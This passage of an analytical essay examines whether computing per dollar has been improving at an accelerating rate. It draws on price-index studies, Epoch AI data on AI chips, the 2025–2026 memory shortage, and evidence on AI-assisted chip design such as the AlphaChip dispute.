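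These falls are much smaller than the ones Nordhaus found. He cites an official price index for computers and peripherals whose decline from 1969 to 2004 implies that prices halved every 3.7 years after inflation. His own measure of computing power per dollar implies that the price of computation halved every 1.4 years over almost the same period. The official index covers whole computers, including parts such as disk drives and cases that do not get cheaper as fast as computation does. Nordhaus also points out that the government's indexes at the time did not measure performance directly.

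The economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2015) that the official price index for processors had badly understated price declines after the mid-2000s. The index tracked the price of each chip model over time, which works as long as the manufacturer cuts the price of an old chip when a better one appears. Suppose a $300 processor gets a successor that is twice as fast and also costs $300. If the old chip drops to $150, the index correctly falls by half. If its list price stays at $300 until the manufacturer withdraws it, the index does not change, although buyers now get twice the performance for the same money. Intel moved towards the second practice during the 2000s. By comparing new chips with one another, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel found that quality-adjusted processor prices were still falling by roughly 40% a year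 between the late 2000s and 2013.

Coyle and Hampton's figures support them on the direction of the error but not on its full size. In 2005–2015 the official price index for chips fell by 5% a year, while Coyle and Hampton's measure of CPU cost fell by 19% a year, about half the rate of 36% a year that they found for 2000–2005. The official statistics therefore exaggerated a real slowdown after 2005. After 2015 the two measures agree, at about 3% a year.

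Better price measurement may also weaken the case for a speed-up in the 1990s. Coyle and Hampton describe later work by Byrne and others that measures chip output by the number of transistors. That series shows a milder slowdown since the late 2000s than official data do, and also a milder boom in the 1990s.

### Tuomi and Kurzweil on prices

In his 2002 article, Tuomi used price studies to dispute the popular claim that the cost of computing halves every 18 months. He reported that economists around 1990 generally found quality-adjusted price declines of 20 to 30% a year, and wrote that this meant a halving every 45 to 32 months. For later years, he cited work by Berndt, Dulberger and Rappaport on desktop computers and by Pakes on personal computers in general.

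Tuomi's halving times are wrong. A price that falls by a share d each year halves in ln 2 / −ln(1 − d) years, but his results match ln 2 / ln(1 + d), the formula for the doubling time of something that grows by d each year. For example, a price that falls 50% a year halves in 12 months, but the growth formula gives more than 20 months.

| Study | Fall per year | Tuomi's halving time | Correct halving time |
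|---|---|---|---|
| Berndt and colleagues, 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| Berndt and colleagues, 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| Berndt and colleagues, 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |
| Pakes, 1995–2000 | 17% | 53 months | 45 months |

With the correction, the evidence partly contradicts him. By the late 1990s, desktop prices were halving in less than 18 months, considerably faster than in the 1980s. His conclusion still holds for the 1980s and before, when prices fell 20 to 30% a year and so halved every 23 to 37 months.

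Tuomi's better argument is that the studies contradict one another. Pakes arrived at 45 months and Berndt's group at 16, though they covered nearly the same years. Both had to decide how much a faster processor or a larger memory is worth. Economists infer this from market prices, using what they call a hedonic index. If a computer with a 100 MHz processor costs $500 more than one with 60 MHz, and a year later costs what the slower one did, the index records $500 of progress. The results depend on which features the index includes, and the important ones change every few years. Tuomi adds that such an index measures improvements in existing features but not the value of entirely new uses, such as what a computer gained from the internet.

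Chip prices followed no single trend either. Tuomi takes his figures from Bruce Grimm of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, whose indexes have been part of the national accounts since 1996, according to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*. Quality-adjusted memory prices fell by 41% a year in 1974–1979, 37% in 1980–1985 and only about 19% in 1986–1996. Memory prices were falling more slowly just as desktop prices began to fall faster. Processor prices fell by an average of 35% a year between 1985 and 1996, but by 12% in 1988 and 66% in 1995.

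Kurzweil replied to Tuomi in *Exponential Growth an Illusion?* (2003) that the exact doubling time in months matters little, and that direct measures such as calculations per dollar show exponential growth whatever the price indexes show. He was right about the long-run average. Nordhaus measured performance directly and found a faster decline in cost than any of the price studies of whole computers. But Kurzweil's reply defends only his weaker claim, that growth is exponential, and does not help to show that the doubling time has been shrinking.

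### Steady acceleration or a few jumps?

The table converts all the series to the same units. For prices, a halving of cost counts as a doubling of computing per dollar.

| Series | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 1910–1950 | 26% | 3 years |
| | 1950–1966 | 41% | 2 years |
| | around 2000 | 100% | 1 year |
| Gray | 1890–1960 | 10% | 7 years |
| | 1955–1985 | 35% | 2.3 years |
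| | 1985–1999, with software | 100% | 1 year |
| Nordhaus | before 1945 | 0.6% | over 100 years |
| | 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| | 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 years |
| | 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| | 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| | 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 years |
| | 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years |
| Coyle and Hampton, CPUs | 2000–2005 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| | 2005–2015 | 23% | 3.4 years |
| | 2015–2022 | 3% (9% without one score) | 21 years (8 years) |
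| Koomey, computations per joule | 1940s–2000 | 56% | 1.6 years |
| | after 2000 | 31% | 2.6 years |
| US national accounts, whole computers | 1959–2009 | 19% | 4 years |
| | 1995–1999 | 30% | 2.7 years |
| | 2010–2013 | 2% | 34 years |

Nordhaus's estimates are the most useful for telling steady acceleration from a series of jumps, because they give a separate growth rate for each decade. The rate rose twice, after 1945 and after 1985, and fell at the other four points, whereas steady acceleration would have raised it every decade. Only the two rises are statistically significant, although the fall after 1975 comes close. Nordhaus could not explain the slower growth of the 1960s and 1970s.

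His data therefore fit a simpler description about as well, in which computing per dollar hardly grew before the mid-1940s, then doubled every 1.9 years until 1980 and every 1.1 years until 2006. Gray's three periods follow the same pattern, and his second change also comes in the 1980s. Growth could still have accelerated slowly and steadily after 1945. Nordhaus's growth rate was about a third higher in logarithmic terms at the end of his record than in the first decade after the war, and a gradual rise of that size would be too small to distinguish from the scatter between decades. But the data can be explained without such an acceleration, and the nearly constant growth of energy efficiency over the same half-century shows no sign of it.

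Changes in the growth rate match Kurzweil's succession of technologies only loosely. The jump in the 1940s coincided with the arrival of vacuum tubes, but the relay computers in Nordhaus's sample date only from 1939 to 1944, so tubes overtook relays before relays had much time to level off. Transistor computers enter the sample in 1956, but the growth rate did not rise. Microprocessors enter in 1971, and the slowest decade since the war followed soon after. The jump in the 1980s came midway through the era of integrated circuits, without a change of technology in Kurzweil's sense.

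His claim of a rising rate also implies a forecast. If the number of doublings per year had kept rising at the pace his figures give for 1950 to 2000, computing per dollar would have doubled about 23 times between 2005 and 2022. By Coyle and Hampton's average for CPUs, it doubled between three and four times, though GPUs improved faster.

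## Have AI chips sped up the trend?

AI chips have kept computing per dollar doubling roughly every two years, while ordinary processors have fallen far behind that pace. Growth from AI chips may have been slightly faster since 2023, but the record is too short to establish a lasting acceleration, and shortages in 2026 pushed prices up.

An AI chip is a processor for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplication of large matrices, or tables of numbers. Nvidia's GPUs account for most of the market, and Google and Amazon design their own chips.

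### Performance per dollar and per watt

The research institute Epoch AI measures the price-performance of AI chips by dividing the total computing power of those sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. After inflation, this measure grew by 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025.

Until mid-2024, when buyers mostly bought Nvidia's H100, price-performance grew by only 6% a year. It then grew by close to 100% a year as buyers switched to the next generation, Blackwell. The record is short, with twelve quarters and one such switch, and the growth rate depends on how it is calculated. Between the first quarter and the last, price-performance rose 2.5-fold, which is 40% a year instead of 49%.

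Older estimates of the growth rate are lower. In a study of GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or every 2.07 years for the GPUs that researchers used for machine learning. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) still gives an average doubling time of about 2.5 years across chip generations since the early 2010s, and treats Blackwell as continuing that pattern.

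The table compares these figures with those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which covers the largest installations of AI chips. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals. Doubling every two years is equivalent to growth of 41% a year.

| Performance | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per dollar, all GPUs | 2006–2021 | 33% | 2.5 years |
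| Per dollar, machine-learning GPUs | 2006–2021 | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Per dollar, AI chips sold | 2023–2025 | 49% (36–66%) | 1.7 years (1.4–2.3) |
| Per chip, leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 60% (50–70%) | 1.5 years (1.3–1.7) |
| Per watt, leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 34% (25–43%) | 2.4 years (1.9–3.1) |

Only performance per chip grew clearly faster than a two-year doubling, and that measure does not account for the rising price and power use of each chip. It also reflects which chips the owners of the largest systems buy. For AI chips in general, Pilz and colleagues cite growth of 38% a year in 16-bit performance.

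Estimates of how fast AI chips are becoming more energy-efficient differ somewhat. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the doubling time at two years. Epoch's later overview repeats the 40% figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean annual growth of only 29%. Its example is Nvidia's B200 of 2024, which does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, or a doubling every 2.5 years. Koomey found a doubling time of 2.6 years for computers in general after 2000, so AI chips are improving at best slightly faster than that, and still much more slowly than computers did in the preceding half-century, when efficiency doubled every 1.6 years.

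Nordhaus found a doubling every 1.1 years for computers between 1995 and 2006, which is faster than Epoch's newest estimate for AI chips. Progress in AI chips looks exceptionally fast compared with that of the CPUs in Coyle and Hampton's study, but part of the recent gain came from moving work from CPUs to GPUs, a one-time switch like the earlier one from mainframes to personal computers.

### Huang's law

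In 2018 Jensen Huang said that Nvidia's GPUs had become 25 times faster in five years, whereas under Moore's law they would have become only ten times faster. That is a doubling every 1.1 years, a pace journalists began to call Huang's law. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, later put the gain at a thousandfold in ten years, from the K20X of 2012 to the H100 of 2022.

Dally credited a factor of 16 to shorter number formats, 12.5 to instructions that do more work at a time, and only 2.5 to better manufacturing. He credited another factor of 2 to skipping multiplications by zero, but that gain is available only if half the numbers in a neural network are zeros in a suitable pattern, which is often not the case.

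In its study of GPUs up to 2021, Epoch AI called the growth in performance per dollar "much slower than what is implied by Huang's law". The two claims are compatible, because Huang was describing how fast a chip performs favourable tasks, while Epoch measured how much computation a dollar buys. Only Epoch's measure is relevant to the argument about price-performance.

### From the P100 to the H100

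Nvidia's published specifications allow a similar breakdown for two of its chips, the P100 of 2016 and the H100 of 2022. The first three rows of the table cover the silicon and its clock speed. The fourth row shows how much arithmetic each transistor contributes, and the fifth shows the length of the numbers used in that arithmetic.

| Source of the gain | P100 | H100 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
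| Chip area | 610 mm² | 814 mm² | 1.3 |
| Transistors per mm² | 25 million | 98 million | 3.9 |
| Clock rate | 1.48 GHz | 1.83 GHz | 1.2 |
| 16-bit operations per cycle, per million transistors | 0.94 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| Bits per number at top speed | 16 | 8 | 2.0 |
| Operations per second | 21 trillion | 1,979 trillion | 93 |

The five unrounded factors multiply to 93. Larger chips, denser transistors and a faster clock together account for a factor of only 6.5. Specialised circuits and shorter numbers account for the remaining factor of about 14.

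Power rose from 300 to 700 watts. It isn't a separate factor in the table, because a chip uses the extra power to run more transistors at a higher clock rate. But the H100 could not reach its full speed without that extra power.

The price rose sixfold, from $5,700 to $34,000. Epoch estimates that computation per dollar rose seventeenfold, doubling about every 1.5 years. When both chips use 16-bit numbers, speed rose 47-fold, and computation per dollar rose about eightfold, doubling every two years.

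Only some of these improvements can continue for long:

- **Density** can still rise, but the newest manufacturing processes add far less per step than a doubling.
- **Area** has almost run out for a single chip, since the H100 fills 95% of the largest field that a lithography machine can expose. Blackwell processors join two such chips in one package, which takes twice the silicon.
- **Power** can rise as long as buyers pay for electricity and cooling. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell model from 2025, uses up to 1,400 watts.
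- **Specialised circuits** have already captured most of what they can save. By Dally's figures, fetching and preparing an instruction once took about 20 times as much energy as the 16-bit calculation itself. The H100's circuits multiply small matrices in one instruction, which brings this overhead down to about a fifth of the energy of the arithmetic. Removing the rest would save only a sixth of the total.

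Shorter number formats need more explanation, because they have contributed so much and have so little room left.

### How short can a number be?

A computer stores a fractional number as a sign, a set of digits and an exponent that fixes the position of the point. With 32 bits it can keep about seven decimal digits, and with 16 bits about three. The usual 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives.

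Neural networks tolerate such coarse numbers because each result is a sum of thousands of products, and many of the rounding errors cancel. Programs also store a common scale factor for each small block of numbers. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, since each number takes half the memory and needs a smaller multiplication circuit.

Halving 32 bits three times gives 4 bits, and only two more halvings are possible before each number is a single bit. Epoch AI judges that there is "little or no room to shrink further". A forecast that extends the past decade's growth therefore depends on a source of improvement that chip designers have nearly used up.

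Epoch tries to remove this effect from its estimate of 49% a year by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long then gets the same score. But this removes only part of the effect. The GB300 does 15 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second and its sister model, the GB200, does 10 quadrillion, but both do about 5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second. If Epoch had rated the GB300 by its 8-bit speed, price-performance would have risen about 2.1-fold by the end of 2025 instead of 2.5-fold, or about 30% a year instead of 40%.

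Peak speed can also mislead because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives an example in which a GB200 generating a language model's answer takes longer to read numbers from memory than to calculate with them. The GB300 has faster 4-bit arithmetic but the same memory bandwidth, so it is little faster at this task.

Counting operations can also understate progress. According to a November 2026 summary on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Faster memory and better connections between chips account for the difference.

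### Better chips or more chips?

The growth of AI computing looks much faster for whole installations than for single chips. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, doubling every nine months. The number of chips in each system and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year.

Better chips seem to account for half of this growth, but they also cost more. Performance per system rose 2.5-fold a year and hardware cost per system rose 1.9-fold, so performance per dollar rose about 1.3-fold. Measured in doublings, larger budgets account for about 70% of the growth and cheaper computation for 30%. Power needs doubled every year.

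These estimates cover only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputers by performance, and Pilz and colleagues expect their cost figures to be off by up to a factor of three. Comparisons between single systems are even less reliable. Summit, a US government machine that led in 2019, had 27,648 chips and cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. Colossus, which the company xAI was running by March 2025, had 200,000 chips and cost an estimated $7 billion. Colossus was more than 50 times as fast and cost 35 times as much, so performance per dollar would have risen by only about 50% in six years. However, public buyers often get larger discounts, so this comparison probably understates progress.

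The same division works for training compute, the total number of calculations that go into training an AI model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts its growth for the largest language models at fivefold a year since 2020. If each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation as a year earlier, the factor that remains is

5 / 1.49 ≈ 3.4.

Developers have to make up this factor of 3.4 by spending more, training for longer and getting more out of each chip. The longest training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, according to Pilz and colleagues, which leaves a factor of about 2.4 for larger systems and better use of each chip. Epoch separately estimates that the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Part of that growth pays for the longer runs, and the rest is enough to explain the remaining factor of 2.4.

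Price-performance accounts for about a quarter of the doublings in training compute since 2020. Training compute has grown about 10,000-fold in that time, while price-performance growing at 49% a year would have increased about tenfold. This calculation is rough because Epoch measured price-performance only from 2023, but the older, slower estimates would give hardware an even smaller share.

Spending also cannot grow at this rate indefinitely. If the trends found by Pilz and colleagues continue, the leading system in 2030 will cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, the output of about nine nuclear reactors. If budgets and the length of training runs stopped growing, growth would come only from better price-performance and better use of the chips, and would fall from fivefold a year to not much more than 1.5-fold.

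Pilz and colleagues describe a reinforcing cycle in which investment pays for larger AI systems, more capable systems attract users, and the users attract further investment. This cycle resembles the growth in spending that Kurzweil put into his equations. It has greatly increased how much computing AI companies use. However, it has not made price-performance grow much faster than usual since 2023, and by 2026 it was pushing prices up.

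### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

Epoch's price series ends in December 2025, so it misses most of the rise in memory prices. DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, went up most. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites contract prices for a standard 16-gigabit chip that rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. This 5.5-fold increase is about two and a half doublings, which would cancel five years of progress if memory prices normally halved every two years.

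The cause is demand from AI data centres. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips placed beside the processor. Manufacturers have given HBM priority over ordinary memory. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page lists HBM and advanced packaging as the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025, ahead of the processor chips. Running AI models also takes a lot of ordinary memory in servers.

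TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that memory would take up 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, with total spending growing by half in 2027. On those figures, the entire increase would go to memory, and spending on everything else would fall by about 9%.

Renting a GPU has become more expensive as well. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that rental prices have risen 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200 since January 2026. Someone who rents a B200 therefore gets less than half as much computing per dollar as in January. Even the A100, a chip from 2020, costs more to rent than it did at the start of the year.

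The level of H100 rental prices is less certain than their direction. In mid-October an index of actual rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The cloud company Nebius raised its list price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

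Wafer prices seem to have risen much less. According to trade reports in late 2025, TSMC planned to raise prices for advanced processes by 3 to 10% in 2026.

Makers of phones and computers compete for the same memory, and their shipments fell by about 20%, according to TechRadar. Evertiq's forecast for the last quarter of 2026, *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026), describes consumer electronics companies as increasingly unable to absorb rising memory prices. The shortage may also affect the design of AI chips. ITHome's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026) reports that Nvidia was considering cutting the memory in each planned Rubin Ultra processor by a third, so that the same supply could go into 50% more processors.

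### A lasting change or excess demand?

Most of the evidence points to excess demand. The $48 memory chip is the same product that sold for $8.70 eleven months earlier, and its manufacturing cost cannot plausibly have risen fivefold since then. DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year before, although the amount of memory shipped rose by only about 4%. The three largest manufacturers also reported record profits. If memory had become harder to make, higher costs would have taken up much more of the extra revenue.

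Forecasters disagree about how long the shortage will last. Memory suppliers expect tight supply into 2028 and beyond, though they have an interest in persuading customers to sign long contracts. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect the leading manufacturers to supply 30 to 50% less for two or three quarters.

TrendForce, by contrast, expects the industry's output to keep growing through 2028. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports its forecast that DRAM prices will rise more slowly in each half of 2027, by a total of 8 to 31% over the year. UDN's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下* reports a main scenario in which contract prices then fall from the first quarter of 2028, as new factories open and growth in server sales slows. In a scenario worse for manufacturers,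 prices start falling a quarter earlier because server makers run down their stocks and AI cloud companies cut investment.

Demand could also keep growing faster than supply for longer. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens, the pieces of words that language models process, was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. Epoch calls these estimates highly uncertain. The gap cannot keep widening for many years, because rising prices drive customers away or push them towards smaller models that need less computing.

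If the price of memory returned to its 2025 level in 2028 and then halved every two years again, it would stay three years behind its earlier path but fall at the same long-run rate. AI chips are less certain to return to their old rate of improvement, even with cheap memory, because designers would have to replace the gains that have come from shorter numbers and specialised circuits since 2016.

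## Do better computers help to make better computers?

Chip designers will have to use software that runs on existing chips to look for new gains. This dependence is the most direct evidence for feedback, in which better computers speed up the making of better computers. No one could design a modern chip without computers. It is much less certain that faster computers have shortened the time between chip generations, because chips have also become harder to design.

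### From drafting film to software

The designers of the Intel 4004 drew its 2,250 transistors by hand. Technicians cut the pattern of each layer out of red plastic film, and a camera reduced the pattern to the size of the chip. At one transistor a minute, a draughtsman could draw the 4004 in a working week. Nvidia's GB202, with 92.2 billion transistors, would take him about 770,000 years. Even if he drew each repeated circuit only once, there would be far too much wiring between the copies to draw by hand.

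Software now does most of this work, in roughly these steps:

1. Engineers describe the chip's behaviour in a language such as Verilog, which resembles a programming language. A line might tell the chip to add two numbers at each tick of the clock and store the result.
2. A synthesis program translates the description into a netlist, a list of small logic circuits and the connections between them.
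3. Engineers make a floorplan, which fixes the positions of the largest parts. These are mostly blocks of memory, known as macros.
4. Other programs place the millions of small circuits, called standard cells, and route the wires.
5. Checking programs calculate whether every signal arrives in time and whether a factory can print the layout. If not, the engineers return to an earlier step.

Software of this kind spread during the 1980s, when Moravec saw product cycles shorten. The acceleration was real, but it came largely from replacing manual work, which can happen only once.

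After that, faster computers had to handle larger designs. Suppose a new chip has twice as many components as the last one, and the computers used to design it are twice as fast. A program whose work grows in proportion to the number of components takes as long as before, but one that compares every pair of components has four times as much work and takes twice as long. Engineers avoid the second kind of program where they can, and divide a chip into blocks they can design separately. Even so, *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) reports that engineers waited up to 72 hours for commercial software to evaluate a single floorplan.

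Faster computers may therefore be necessary to keep transistor counts growing exponentially without making them grow any faster, as in Kurzweil's simpler equations.

### Simulating a chip before making it

A factory can take more than three months to process a wafer, so mistakes found only in the finished chip are expensive. Engineers use simulation to find them earlier.

Circuit simulators such as SPICE, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released in the early 1970s, calculate the voltages and currents in a circuit. The current flowing into any junction of wires must equal the current flowing out, so the program guesses the voltages, corrects them until this is true at every junction, and then repeats the process for the next tiny fraction of a second. Device simulators divide a single transistor into a grid and calculate the electric field and the movement of charge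 at each point, which lets engineers compare transistor shapes without making all of them.

Neither method can handle a whole processor, so engineers test the complete design with simpler programs that track only 0s and 1s. For a large chip, such a program might get through 1,000 clock cycles a second, while the finished chip runs at 3 billion. Simulating one second of the chip's operation would then take about five weeks. Companies also use emulators, which are cabinets of reprogrammable chips that imitate the new design. At a million cycles a second, an emulator would take 50 minutes to do the same work.

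Emulators are a clear case of chips helping to make chips, and better emulators let engineers run more tests before production. But larger chips also need more tests, because they have more parts that can interact in unexpected ways.

### Correcting the masks

Lithography also needs computers, because light blurs the mask's pattern when projecting it onto the wafer. To compensate, a program divides the edges of the pattern into short segments and calculates the image they would produce. It then shifts each segment to reduce the error and repeats the calculation many times. A more thorough method, inverse lithography, treats the mask as a grid of points and searches for the arrangement that gives the best image.

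A grid of points 10 nm apart has about 8.6 trillion points over the 858 square millimetres of a full EUV exposure, and halving the spacing quadruples that number. The work therefore grows about as fast as feature density.

Nvidia claimed in 2023 that its GPUs could compute in eight hours a mask that took two weeks on CPUs, a 42-fold speedup. A chip's schedule shortens by much less, perhaps only a week or two out of several years, because manufacturers can compute many masks at once. The larger benefit may be that faster computation lets engineers make more accurate corrections and so print smaller features.

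### Google's chip-placement dispute

The best-known claim that AI speeds up chip design concerns floorplanning. Mirhoseini and colleagues, most of them at Google, trained a neural network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a score. The network puts macros on a grid one at a time. Another program then places clusters of standard cells around them, and the network receives the score

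reward = −(wire length) − 0.01 × (congestion) − 0.01 × (density).

Congestion measures how crowded the wiring is, and density measures how tightly the parts are packed. The score is only a quick estimate of a layout's quality, because a full evaluation takes too long to repeat thousands of times. Google's researchers first trained the network for 48 hours on up to 20 other blocks of circuitry, so that it could apply what it had learned to a new one.

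They reported that the method produced a floorplan in under six hours, while engineers took months. An earlier version of the paper, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), gives "several weeks" for the manual layouts. The table compares the method's layouts with manual ones for five blocks of a TPU, Google's AI chip. The timing miss is how late the slowest signal arrives, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second).

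| Block | Timing miss, manual | Timing miss, Google's method | Change in power | Change in wire length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 | 84 | −4.0% | +0.3% |
| 2 | 75 | 59 | −12.1% | −6.1% |
| 3 | 18 | 11 | −2.8% | +0.3% |
| 4 | 58 | 52 | +1.8% | −2.3% |
| 5 | 107 | 68 | +1.5% | −3.7% |

The method reduced the worst timing miss on all five blocks, but on average it cut power by only 3% and wire length by 2%. If the results are right, it mainly saved engineers' time.

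Other researchers questioned the time saved and the quality of the layouts. Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, compared two separate evaluations and concluded that Google's method did worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing, and was slower. Simulated annealing is a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout. It keeps the changes that improve the layout and, early in the search, some that make it worse, to avoid getting stuck.

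In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied that Markov had co-written one of the two evaluations and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. They objected that Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, in the other evaluation, had skipped the preliminary training, used 26 parallel processes to collect experience instead of 512, stopped training too early, and tested older chip technologies. *Nature*, which had published the 2021 paper, investigated the complaints and let the results stand, with an addendum.

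Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) have since revised *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* to meet these objections. The November 2025 version uses the trained AlphaChip network that Google released in 2024, along with 256 collecting processes, twice the recommended length of training, and 7 nm test chips. Annealing still produced shorter wires in seven of nine cases, though AlphaChip did better on total timing errors in six. The next table gives the results for one of the larger test chips.

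| Method | Hours taken | Processor-hours | Total wire length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | 64 | 21,507 | 33.2 m |
| Simulated annealing | 11 | 896 | 28.9 m |
| Commercial software (Cadence) | 0.3 | 2.6 | 23.1 m |
| Human experts | under 12 | not applicable | 25.9 m |

AlphaChip would have finished sooner on Google's hardware, which Cheng and colleagues estimate trains about 2.6 times as fast as theirs. But the human experts' time is the strongest evidence against the claim of a large speed-up. If specialists can place the macros of a large public test chip in half a day, much of the "months" at Google probably went into repeated evaluation and revision, or into difficulties that the public designs lack.

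Google's main evidence for AlphaChip is that it uses the method to design its own chips. Goldie and colleagues count 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium. They argue that Google would not risk a multi-billion-dollar project to defend a research paper. They also describe a blind internal comparison in 2020, in which their method beat one commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, not counting ties. Software licences prevented them from publishing the details.

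Use in production is good evidence that the layouts work, but not that other methods would have taken longer or done worse. AlphaChip trained on TPU blocks, so it may perform better on them than on the public test chips. Outsiders cannot check this without Google's designs. Patrick Madden, a chip-design researcher, suggested to Communications of the ACM that Google could run the public benchmarks itself. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published outside reproduction of the 2021 results. The speed-up from months to hours therefore remains Google's own claim, and the public tests do not support it.

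### AlphaEvolve and the new design agents

A more recent example from Google is AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes many versions of a program, tests them and develops the best ones further. Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, reported that AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from a circuit that TPUs use to multiply matrices. The change passed checks that the circuit still gave correct results, and engineers included it in an upcoming TPU. Google did not say how much area, power or time the change saved.

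AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to Google's computers, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. That is worth a lot of money at Google's scale. But if computing per dollar improves by 49% a year, as Epoch AI estimated for AI chips, it improves by 0.7% in about six days.

Google DeepMind's post *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. The post also says the system took two days to find better rules for managing a cache, a task that had previously taken people months. The lithography company Substrate used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations run several times faster, though the post gives no exact figure. These are the companies' own results for selected tasks, and none shows how much sooner a finished chip arrived.

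In February 2026 Cadence announced an AI agent for designing and checking chips, and Siemens added AI agents to its checking software, Questa One. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) lists both, along with HWE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can repair bugs in real hardware designs. Such tests measure performance on one task, so a company would have to compare whole projects done with and without the agents to find out how much time they save.

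### Sales that pay for the next generation

Better chips can also help to produce their successors by earning money. Cheaper transistors make new products possible, and the revenue from those products pays for research and factories. This works only if demand responds strongly enough to the fall in price. Suppose that the number of transistors sold, q, depends on their price, p, as q = A × p^(−ε), where A is a constant and ε is the price elasticity of demand. Revenue is then

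p × q = A × p^(1−ε),

which rises as the price falls only if ε is greater than 1. With an elasticity of 1.2, each halving of the price multiplies sales by 2.3 and revenue by 1.15. With an elasticity of 0.8, sales rise only 1.7-fold and revenue falls by 13%. Chipmakers then have less money for the next generation, however good their technology is.

Tuomi calls the chip industry "a laboratory of endogenous growth", meaning that much of its growth came from within the industry and its close partners. In the early 1960s, Robert Noyce offered chips for less than they cost to make because he expected costs to fall as production grew. Microprocessors later let chipmakers sell one design to many customers, who paid their own programmers to adapt it to each use. New software then required faster chips, which gave people a reason to replace computers that still worked.

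The chip industry also came close to running out of demand several times. According to Tuomi, digital clocks and calculators revived demand first, then minicomputers and mainframes. The IBM personal computer revived it again in the mid-1980s, when hardly any chipmaker could make a profit, and the internet did so in the 1990s. He stresses that much of this demand came from inventions outside the chip industry. Better chips made the new products possible but did not guarantee that anyone would invent them in time.

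In 2002 Tuomi expected this self-driven growth to end soon, because chips and computers had become a noticeable part of national economies. He was too early, since smartphones and AI have each created another large market. But his reason for doubt still applies, because the cost of staying in the business has kept rising. He cites a new Intel factory in Ireland that cost $2 billion in 2002. One of the newest lithography machines now costs up to $350 million, more than a sixth of what that factory cost, without adjusting for inflation.

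The revenue link is probably stronger than any effect yet measured from AI in chip design, but it only increases the research budget. Whether a larger budget shortens the doubling time depends on how much research each doubling takes.

### A schedule for the whole industry

Steady progress could also have come from planning. To print smaller transistors, a factory needs a new lithography machine, a suitable photoresist, masks and measuring equipment, all at about the same time. A supplier that finishes years early has no customers, and one that finishes late delays everyone else. From the early 1990s, the US Semiconductor Industry Association therefore published a roadmap that set out which problems the industry had to solve and by when. The roadmap later became an international project and last appeared in 2016. The engineering organisation IEEE has since published a successor, but it has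 less influence over manufacturers' schedules.

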